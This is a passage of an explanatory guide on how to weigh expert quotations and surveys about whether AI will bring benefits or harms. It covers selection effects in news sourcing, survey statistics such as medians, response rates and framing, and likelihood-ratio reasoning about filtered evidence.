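# Using expert quotations and surveys to estimate whether AI will bring benefits or harms

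## Decide what you want to learn from the experts

People arguing about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will bring benefits or harms rely largely on two kinds of expert evidence: quotations, in which a journalist or essayist reports what one researcher said, and surveys, in which an organisation asks many researchers the same questions and publishes the totals. Quotations and surveys often seem to contradict each other, but usually only because they answer different questions.

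### Three alarmed researchers and a hopeful majority

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying its work was too dangerous. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported his warning alongside two others. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book on the subject, called extinction the most likely outcome. The story also quotes sceptics, but its premise comes from these three people.

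*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

Both reports can be accurate. In the same survey, about one in ten of the 2,704 people who answered the question put at least a 25% chance on outcomes about as bad as human extinction. That is roughly 270 researchers, enough for ninety news stories to each quote three different alarmed experts accurately.

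Many respondents were also both hopeful and alarmed. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Multiplying that 48% by the hopeful share of the sample shows that about a third of all respondents were both. Hubinger could belong to the hopeful majority, judging by his figure alone, but Soares could not, given his view.

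Some of the difference between the story and the survey may reflect a real change in opinion, since the survey dates from autumn 2023. AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, ran another round in December 2024, and the median probability given for extinction or a comparable catastrophe rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

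### Three questions, and what it takes to get from one to the next

A reader of a story that quotes an expert on AI may want to know what that expert believes, what researchers as a group believe, or what will happen, and each question needs different evidence.

A quotation is good evidence of what a person believes, especially if it is complete and includes a date and a number. Without a number, the wording can be vague. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, a phrase that could describe a 2% chance about as well as a 40% chance. Relying on quotations also assumes that people say in public what they think. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that some executives and senior researchers he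 used to work with tone down their fears for the press. A cynic would suspect that they exaggerate their fears instead, to make their products sound powerful.

A survey is the natural evidence for what researchers believe as a group. Quoted experts also make claims about the group. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He was well placed to hear such views, but "many" is not a proportion, and anyone's impression of a profession depends on which colleagues they talk to.

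You can therefore infer a group's belief from one member's only if you assume that the speaker is typical or know how untypical they are. Sharing an employer with the rest of the group doesn't make the speaker typical. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

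The premise usually fails because of a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases you see were chosen, or chose themselves, in a way related to what you want to learn. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University began, the audience's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was between 40% and 60%. Surveyed AI researchers had given 5% on a similar question. People who attend an event about extinction are not a random sample, but the study also lists changed wording, a different answer format and a gap of more than two years among the likely causes of the difference.

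How much a piece of evidence should change your mind depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose that either half of all researchers fear extinction or only a tenth do, and that one researcher, picked at random, turns out to fear it. The chance of this was 50% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of the first. This calculation assumes that the researcher was picked at random, which is not how reporters choose whom to quote.

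In survey results, the *median* is the middle answer when all are ranked, and the *mean* is the sum of all answers divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, because the one very high answer raises the mean but not the median. Real answers show the same pattern. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2% and the mean was 7%. Neither number shows how widely the answers vary. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the December 2024 round had a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

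The *response rate* is the share of people invited to a survey who answered it. Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. This low rate biases the results only if the 85% who didn't answer hold different opinions from those who did. This is called *non-response bias*.

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or form of a question rather than by a change of opinion. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They randomly chose half the respondents to receive fixed probabilities and estimate the number of years, and gave the rest fixed years and asked for the probabilities. HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second's.

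The last thing you might want to learn is what will happen. Even if every researcher answered candidly, a survey would only establish what researchers think. Using it to predict the future means assuming that their opinions match what will happen. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that will shape the result. The test of a forecaster is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Hardly any such record exists for advanced AI because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, the field lacks forecasts that have come due. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Trends in computing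 hardware, measured capabilities and economic analysis also provide evidence about the future, without relying on survey answers.

Professionals mix these questions up too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of their fellow panelists would say that each of several scenarios best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to pick the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as if the experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the panel, the institute restored the original wording after a reader objected.

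### "Benefits or harms" is not one quantity

AI Impacts asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The table below shows how a hypothetical researcher might answer. Its last two columns assign points to each outcome under two views of how bad a catastrophe would be. The probabilities and points are invented.

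| Effect on humanity | Her probability | Points, if catastrophe mirrors the best case | Points, if catastrophe is far worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | +100 | +100 |
| On balance good | 40% | +20 | +20 |
| Neutral | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 10% | −20 | −20 |
| Extremely bad | 10% | −100 | −1,000 |
| Average | | +26 | −64 |

This expert sounds optimistic if you ask her for the *most likely outcome*. She gives "on balance good" the highest single probability, and she gives good outcomes a total of 70%, compared with 20% for bad ones. But if you ask her for the *chance of an extreme outcome*, she gives catastrophe a one in ten chance, which would make the news. A reporter could accurately quote either half of her answer.

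The *average over all outcomes* is harder to estimate because it needs weights as well as probabilities. On the milder view, her average is well above zero, but it turns negative if she scores a catastrophe below −360 points, which makes it more than 3.6 times as bad as the best case is good. Choosing that score is a moral judgement, partly about future generations, and knowing how neural networks work does not help with it. Two researchers with identical forecasts can choose completely different scores.

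You may also want to learn *who gains or loses*. AI could benefit humanity on average while leaving large groups worse off. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents saw cause for substantial or extreme concern that AI will worsen economic inequality. The benefits are already uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Survey questions also differ in whose welfare they cover. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, but their answers don't show what they expect for humanity in the long run.

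Even "extreme outcome" needs a definition. Several AI Impacts survey questions cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would include a future in which people survive without any say over their fate. Soares, by contrast, told Scripps News that he meant literally everyone dying. An answer of 10% to one of those survey questions is therefore not the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies.

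Many researchers hold the mixed position. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. In that poll, 48.5% expected a good long-run effect, and nearly 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must hold both views.

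### Who counts as an expert

"AI experts" may mean at least five groups of people, and they do not agree with one another.

Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences are the easiest experts to list, which is one reason the AI Impacts surveys use them. They know the technology, though many work on problems far from the most advanced systems. Staff at the leading AI companies see those systems first, but they have salaries and often shares at stake. They also publish less than they used to, so conference lists probably miss many of them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 named that automation among the most severe and urgent risks.

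Safety researchers study the dangers of AI for a living, and how much weight to give their views depends partly on whether that makes them better judges. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation could arise because people grow worried as they learn the arguments, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them. If the second explanation is right, the greater familiarity of worried experts is weak evidence that their concern is justified.

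The rules for joining a panel can determine what kind of experts it includes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's replies. Of its 272 participants, 269 had worked on AI risk for two years or more, and only nine reported working at a frontier AI company. Such a panel can rank risks with some authority, but it is a poor guide to what the average machine-learning researcher thinks.

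Social scientists know about labour markets, institutions and the spread of technologies, which matter a great deal for who gains or loses from AI and hardly come up in a machine-learning degree. Forecasters may have no special knowledge of AI, but those called *superforecasters* have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

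Which experts to consult depends on the claim, and one claim may need several groups of them. In a common extinction scenario, an AI system designs a virus, gets it built and has it released. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that the laboratory steps would be more likely to fail than work. A specialist in language models has no particular expertise in those steps.

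### The order of work

It makes sense to begin with the quotations, since most readers see them first. This means finding out how the quoted researchers were chosen, how much a chosen quotation can show, and then exactly what each one claims. The surveys come next, starting with the questions and answers, then who responded and who did not, and finally the cases where two surveys seem to disagree. Quotations and surveys show what people believe, but only researchers' forecasting record shows how much weight those beliefs deserve as a guide to the future, so it has to come before any attempt to combine the evidence into an estimate.

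## Find out how the quoted researchers were chosen

Several people can keep a researcher's opinion from reaching the reader. A reporter has to know the researcher, or a press office has to suggest them. The researcher has to agree to talk and be free to say what they think. The reporter then keeps a sentence or two of the interview, and an editor writes the headline. The *selection rule* is the procedure, stated or not, that brought a particular speaker and sentence into print. Reporters hardly ever state it in their stories, but media scholars have measured parts of it, mostly by counting who appears in AI news.

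### Reporters call people they already know

The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* has the most detailed evidence on which academics reporters turn to. Scott Brennen and three colleagues used Google Scholar to list the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in the United Kingdom, and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched coverage from September 1980 to September 2019 in 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name alongside AI keywords. Ten people accounted for 77% of the British mentions, and another ten for 70% of the American ones. More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions.

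Among a few hundred leading researchers, those whom colleagues cited more often did not appear in the news more often. The ten most mentioned people in each country had less than a tenth of their group's academic citations. This shows that something other than citation counts decides which of these researchers reporters call. Reporters may still consider professional standing, since everyone on the list was already eminent.

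The journalists Brennen's team interviewed explained part of this. Finding a new source takes time and may produce nothing usable, whereas a previous source has already proved quick and clear. One reporter admitted that journalists tend to keep using anyone who comes across well, perhaps for longer than they should. Others said they rewrote quotations from press releases or rival publications. Five stories that quote the same researcher may therefore rest on a single interview, in which case the other four add no evidence of what researchers think. These habits repeat the opinions of fluent researchers and leave out those of researchers who hesitate or need ten minutes to explain themselves.

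Canadian news coverage of AI has named one prominent researcher far more often than any critic. For *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues collected 7,244 articles about AI from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021, used software to identify names and topics, and interviewed 14 journalists. In an English summary, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was named nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. No researcher in critical AI studies had more than 40.

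Bengio had also founded Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. Dandurand and colleagues argue that he and a few other prominent scientists spoke in the press for a network of publicly funded laboratories, companies and government programmes, as well as for themselves, and used interviews to promote the technology. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he now leads the *International AI Safety Report*. When reporters depend on so few people, one of them changing his mind can alter the tone of many stories even if the rest of the profession's views stay the same.

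Some reporting is less concentrated. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covers 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Software found the names, and a coder then classified the people quoted. Only about one person in six appeared in more than one article. Elon Musk and Sam Altman appeared most often, but each accounted for less than 3% of the 1,247 appearances. The German count includes teachers, artists and ordinary users, which probably explains some of the difference from a list of top academics.

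How journalists choose experts also changes over time. *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026), a content analysis of five newspapers, reports preliminary findings that the types of experts changed, as did their nationality and gender. A count from 2019 may therefore not reflect who is quoted in 2026.

### Press offices put company researchers forward

Of the 300 academics in the Reuters Institute study, the 49 with ties to industry received 65% of the news mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Brennen's team fitted a statistical model that also accounted for citations, gender, field and length of career, and found that industry affiliation was the strongest predictor of news mentions. In the UK, affiliated scholars received on average about 35 times as many mentions as the others, and in the US about 21 times as many, though the team warns that these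 multiples are very uncertain.

Public relations is one likely influence on who gets quoted, because an announcement usually comes with somebody to quote. A British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day, and some reporters said they regularly wrote stories from press releases. Few universities can match that effort. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises an earlier study of British coverage that linked nearly 60% of articles to an industry product, initiative or announcement.

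Brennen and his colleagues point out that fame may also lead to industry ties, because large companies have hired many of the academics who were already famous. Either way, of the twelve scholars with more than 30 mentions, eleven had worked as university faculty and nine had strong industry ties. The word "professor" under a quotation therefore doesn't establish independence, and it is worth looking up whether the speaker has a second employer.

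How large a share of AI news comes from industry depends heavily on whom one counts.

| Source of the figure | Whom it counts | Share tied to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier British study, via Nielsen | Distinct sources in UK articles on AI | 33% |
| Reuters Institute | News mentions of 300 highly cited academics | 65% |
| Barakat | People quoted in New York Times articles on AI | 67% |
| Lüders and colleagues | People quoted on text-generating AI in ten German titles | 30% |

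The third row comes from *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), which is based on a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Barakat found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and the other 33% came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. She does not report how many articles she sampled, and three months of one newspaper is a narrow base. The 67% includes executives and others in the industry as well as researchers.

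The German figure seems to contradict hers, since scientists, at just under 30%, appeared as often as business people. But Lüders and colleagues also sorted 730 of the speakers by the kind of expertise they offered. About 41% knew how to build AI systems, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Only about 20% offered scientific knowledge of how the systems work, and 25% offered moral judgement. Many of the quoted scientists were discussing ethics and consequences, so developers still outnumbered independent scientists two to one on the technology itself. The coders' agreement on these categories was modest, and the study presents the result as tentative.

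### How much the choice of source affects the tone

Counting employers matters only if people from different employers say different things. In the best test of this, *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed all 208 articles whose central topic was AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained coders recorded whether each article gave more weight to benefits or to drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. A university researcher describing her own system counted as having a stake.

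| People cited in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap is very large, but the choice of source doesn't necessarily cause all of it. Reporters covering a new medical tool naturally quote its developers, and reporters covering a wrongful arrest quote lawyers and campaigners. In both cases the subject determines both the tone and the source. Readers can still use the table to predict an article's tone. An article that quotes only a product's makers will probably be favourable, whatever other researchers think.

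The three newspapers were more cautious than complaints about AI hype would suggest. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor expressions of disappointment, and disappointment was more common than grand promises. Whether benefits or costs dominated in more articles depends on which newspapers are included. Across all three, benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. But the Wall Street Journal supplied nearly half the sample and was by far the most favourable. Without it, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

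### Who agrees to speak, and who is free to

There is much less evidence about the researchers who turn reporters down. Those who accept often have a purpose. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Brennen's team that she wanted to correct mistaken ideas about AI, and David Hogg of the University of Leeds wanted people to understand what the technology does and where its limits are. Researchers who think the public is badly wrong about AI, in either direction, have a reason to talk to reporters. Those with no firm view of AI's future have little reason to, and many would feel unqualified to answer, so undecided researchers may be quoted less often.

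Confidentiality agreements can prevent company employees from speaking freely, and even those who are free to speak may not want to embarrass their employer. Vicsek and colleagues found that 56% of the 32 articles citing a former technology company employee focused mainly on AI's harms, compared with 30% of the 155 citing someone currently working in business.

Some people probably speak honestly only once they have left, and Coxon's claim that senior staff tone down their fears for the press fits that explanation. But people who resign over a disagreement differ from those who stay, and reporters look for former employees when they are already working on a critical story. Either fact could produce the same numbers even if nobody were hiding anything. Some current employees also speak up, as Hubinger's estimate shows. A resignation is good evidence that one person's concern is serious, but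 it shows little about what the colleagues who stayed believe.

### Which sentence survives

A journalist may interview a researcher for half an hour and print twelve words. None of the content analyses here compares complete interviews with the published quotations, so we largely have to infer how this cutting affects the views that reach readers. Journalists probably cut conditions and probabilities first. A Canadian journalist told Dandurand and colleagues that stories had limited room for technical depth, and conditions such as "it depends on whether regulators act" also make dull quotations.

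Extreme language in AI news seems to appear in isolated sentences. Vicsek and colleagues found grandiose promises in only a few articles, concentrated in one or two sentences and often made by industry figures with a stake in the product. The rest of the article could be quite sober. Anyone who takes only those sentences will have a much more extreme text than the published article.

Reporters also assign roles to the people they quote. Barakat observed that the New York Times tended to call industry insiders "experts" without qualification, while it described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley as an "outside expert". It usually presented academics and civil society groups as sceptics, regardless of what they said. A researcher quoted for their doubts may also have praised the technology in parts of the interview that the reporter left out.

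Headlines simplify the story further. Early research cited by Nielsen found that British headlines about generative AI alternated between promising solutions to society's problems and warning of imminent danger. Chivers's story, for example, had "human extinction warning" in its headline, but Christiano's phrase was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. Humanity could lose control and survive, so readers can't infer Christiano's view from the headline.

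### Hopeful statements against fearful ones

Apparently nobody has counted how often news stories since ChatGPT's launch quote researchers who expect AI to go well and how often they quote researchers who expect disaster. The closest count, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, ends about two weeks before the launch.

They selected 1,588 articles from November 2020 to November 2022 in eight newspapers, one quality title and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. Eleven coders recorded each interpretation of AI in the articles and who offered it. One category covered sweeping claims, including "euphoric" statements that presented AI as a revolutionary breakthrough or a cure for many problems, and "apocalyptic" statements that presented it as humanity's downfall or as escaping human control.

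| Speaker | Euphoric | Apocalyptic | Euphoric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 466 | 175 | 73% |
| Business | 144 | 21 | 87% |
| Scientists | 97 | 21 | 82% |
| Civil society | 64 | 51 | 56% |
| Politicians | 26 | 3 | 90% |
| Military and judiciary | 5 | 6 | 45% |

The coders found 802 euphoric statements and 277 apocalyptic ones, a ratio of nearly three to one. Scientists were more euphoric than the average speaker. However, these counts can't replace a poll of scientists' expectations. Zai and colleagues give the example of scientists who describe AI as a great advance in working out protein structures. Someone can believe that and still fear what AI will do to humanity in the long run.

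The pattern fits older research. Nielsen cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. He also reports that computer scientists and technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Both accounts could be accurate, because readers may remember stories about extinction better than the more common ones about office software. The 208 American articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned a threat to humanity's existence only a few times.

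The balance has probably moved since then. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found the reporting more critical than earlier accounts had suggested. A later analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, concludes that established American news organisations have abandoned their early optimism. The fears it lists include existential risk, but also disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental damage, so a rise in fearful coverage doesn't necessarily mean a rise in predictions of extinction.

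The word "critical" is also easy to misread in the Canadian research. Dandurand and colleagues mainly use "critical voices" to mean people who draw attention to present harms such as racism, worker exploitation and the concentration of power. They consider the 2023 letter's warnings about AI's future alarmist and a distraction from those harms. There could be few critics in this sense and still be many frightening quotations from the industry's own scientists.

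### Commentators work in the other direction

News reporters usually start with an event and look for people to explain it, but columnists, essayists and newsletter writers often start with a thesis and look for quotations that support it. When a writer chooses researchers because they agree with the thesis, the number of supporting quotations mainly shows how long the writer searched, because in a field with thousands of researchers, a writer can find ten who support almost any thesis.

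The tone of an article about AI can come from the journalist rather than the experts quoted. In the study by Zai and colleagues, journalists supplied 63% of all the interpretations of AI, far more than any group they quoted. Vicsek and colleagues examined articles that cited only people with a stake in the product but still gave more weight to costs, and found that the journalists had added their own objections. Among New York Times articles with only such sources, 38% emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

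Writers who criticise press coverage of AI are also arguing for a position. Barakat works for a public interest firm concerned with the politics of technology, and Dandurand and colleagues recommend that newsrooms quote more critics. This doesn't discredit their numbers, which someone else could check by counting again. Barakat's individual examples of slanted reporting deserve less weight than her 67%, because a determined reader could probably find examples of the opposite slant in the same newspaper.

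It is sensible to judge commentary by its argument and give almost no weight to the number of researchers who agree with it. A commentator deserves some extra trust for quoting an opponent's best point at length, or for linking to the full interview so that readers can check what the quotation left out.

### What climate news can and cannot teach

In climate reporting, a minority view can get outsized coverage. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (2019), by Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, compared how often 386 prominent people who reject mainstream climate science and 386 highly cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists, though the difference was only 1% in a selection of mainstream outlets.

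Even with a difference of only 1%, equal visibility was misleading, because scientists were far from evenly divided on the causes of climate change. The usual explanation is the "both sides" format, in which a reporter quotes one person for a claim and one against it. The format protects the reporter from accusations of bias, but it makes a field split 97 to 3 look the same as one split 50 to 50.

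The format can have the same effect on coverage of AI. If an article quotes one researcher from the most alarmed tenth of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey and one from the other nine tenths, the alarmed tenth supplies half of the expert testimony. The format also leaves out the mixed views of the many respondents who were both hopeful and alarmed, and who could be quoted on either side.

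But the AI dispute differs from the climate one in important ways. Climate scientists can check claims about past warming against measurements, and their near-agreement rests on that evidence. The AI dispute is about a future without precedent, and no similar body of results shows which side is wrong. The contrarians in the climate study also had far fewer scientific citations than the scientists, whereas the people alarmed about AI include Bengio, one of the founders of the technology. Treating either the worried or the unworried AI researchers as the equivalent of climate contrarians would assume the answer to the question under debate.

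Petersen and his co-authors also drew their contrarians from lists of people already known for their public opposition, such as speakers at contrarian conferences, but drew their scientists from citation records. The contrarians were therefore likely to be visible in the media from the start, which weakens the comparison. A comparison of AI "doomers" with highly cited machine-learning researchers would have the same weakness. Appearing in an article is also different from persuading its readers, since a reporter may mention a person only to refute them.

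### Which way the selection leans

No single correction works for all AI news, because the ways reporters choose sources bias it in different directions. When reporters rely on company sources, they favour promises, especially in stories about products. When they look for newsworthy material, they favour extreme predictions of both benefit and harm, and a prediction of extinction is more newsworthy than one of moderately higher productivity. When they quote two opposing experts side by side, readers can't tell how many researchers agree with each.

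What prompted a story is often the best clue to which of these is at work. If a company has just launched something, its researchers were almost certain to be enthusiastic, so a reservation from one of them would be more informative than their praise. If somebody has just resigned in protest, the obvious people for a reporter to call are others who are alarmed. The Scripps News story followed Coxon's resignation, and alongside his warnings it quoted Hubinger and Soares, who had both already expressed worry publicly. A reporter covering the launch of an AI system for drug discovery that week would have called three different people, and could have quoted them just as accurately.

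## Work out how much a chosen quotation can show

Readers seldom learn how a writer chose the researcher quoted in a story, but they can consider how much the quotation would show either way. It would be far weaker evidence of what researchers generally think if the writer went looking for that view than if the writer quoted whichever researcher came along.

### Ten quotations can support almost any view

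Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, and a columnist wants to quote ten who hold a particular view. If one researcher in a thousand holds it, about 20 people do, and the columnist can find ten of them in a week. If half the field holds it, there are 10,000 to choose from, and the search takes an afternoon. The published column looks the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it how common the view is.

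The column is almost no evidence of how common the view is. If the view is rare, and the number of people who hold it varies by chance around an average of 20, at least ten people will hold it 99.5% of the time. If half the field holds the view, finding ten is practically certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of the view being common is therefore about 1.005, which should move a reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely from 50% to 50.1%.

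Suppose the columnist instead drew ten names at random and all ten researchers held the view. In an evenly split field, the chance of this is about one in a thousand (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). If only one researcher in a thousand held the view, the chance would be one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The likelihood ratio is about 10<sup>27</sup> in favour of the even split, which would settle the question for anyone. Yet the column could contain the same ten sentences whether the columnist drew the names at random or chose them for their views.

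Even a list that a writer searched for sets a minimum on how common a view is. Ten holders in a field of 20,000 are 0.05% of it, so the true share can't be lower. A list is more informative when the writer is likely to run short of people. If one in a thousand held the view, the field would have about 20 holders. If only half of them would talk to a reporter, the chance of finding ten would fall to about 54%, and if only a quarter would, to 3%. A full list would then be real evidence that the view is more common than one in a thousand. But a view with 5% support would have a thousand holders, so a writer could find ten at any plausible rate of refusal.

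Scott Alexander's essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) makes the same point with a trick. It opens with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman. Alexander then admits that he picked the profession more or less at random and knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anyone else. He calls this kind of argument the "Chinese robber fallacy", a name he takes from Alyssa Vance. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer has a million true examples, but they would not show that Chinese people rob more than others do.

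Most people know not to generalise from one example, but a million examples feel like proof. Alexander suggests asking for a rate. He invites readers to judge American police brutality from the stories they have heard, supposing first that the country has 100,000 officers and then that it has 500,000. The same stories give a rate four fifths lower in the second case. Likewise, someone who reads ten frightening quotations about AI needs to know how many researchers the writer could have quoted.

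### When you can't tell whether the writer searched

Most stories fall somewhere between a determined search and a lottery. Let *s* be the chance that the writer searched for the view, and 1 − *s* the chance that the writer picked a researcher at random and printed whatever that person thought. If *p* is the share of researchers who hold the view, a quotation supporting it appears with probability

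*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*

The first term covers a search, which always produces the quotation. The second covers a random pick, which produces it only if the person picked holds the view. The table compares a field in which 50% hold the view with one in which 5% do. The last column shows how confident a reader who started out undecided between the two should be that the share is 50%.

| Chance of a search (*s*) | Probability of the quotation if 50% hold the view | If 5% hold it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in 50% |
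|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 14.5% | 3.79 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 52.5% | 1.43 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90.5% | 1.05 | 51% |

Even a one in ten chance that the writer was searching cuts the likelihood ratio from 10 to less than 4. If *s* is the chance of a search, the ratio can never exceed 1/*s*, whichever two shares the reader compares. So if a search is as likely as not, a single quotation can at most double the odds.

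The formula assumes that a writer who searches for a view always finds an expert to quote, which is safe if 5% of a large field holds that view. It also assumes that the speaker means what the quotation says, and that a writer who isn't searching picks experts at random, although reporters without a thesis still tend to call people they know.

The weakest assumption is that the writer is equally likely to search whether the view is common or rare. Reporters like surprises, so they may search more often when it is rare. Suppose a writer would search with probability 0.9 if only 5% of researchers held the view, and with probability 0.5 if half of them did. The quotation would then appear with probability 0.905 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so the quotation is now weak evidence that few researchers agree with it.

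More quotations don't necessarily help. If ten writers each chose independently, with *s* at 0.5 for each, ten supporting quotations would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 35. But a single writer probably decides once, for the whole article, whether to search. The probability of ten agreeing quotations is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*<sup>10</sup>. Even if *s* is only 0.01, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, compared with 8.5 for one quotation from the same writer. Ten researchers picked at random would hardly ever agree, even in an evenly split field, so their agreement is mainly evidence that the writer searched. Six quotations on one side and four on the other would be better evidence about the field, unless the writer was aiming for balance.

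The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gave a simple version of the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. Filtered evidence is evidence that somebody selected because of which side it supports. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

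The same true report of three heads can imply very different chances that the coin favours heads, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance and would have reported tails just as readily, the chance is 89%. If the speaker wanted to report three heads and picked them from however many there were, the chance is about 59%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%.

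A one-sided case can be evidence against its own conclusion. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky argued that a listener's confidence should rise while a one-sided arguer keeps producing points and drop when the arguer stops, because stopping shows that the arguer has nothing more to say. Gwern's *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models the same effect statistically and finds that a weak argument can make it rational for a listener to become less confident in the conclusion it supports. If a columnist has every reason to quote ten eminent sceptics but quotes only two, both long retired, eminent sceptics are probably scarce. This inference holds only if the columnist tried to find more.

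### A list of names can refute "nobody serious believes this"

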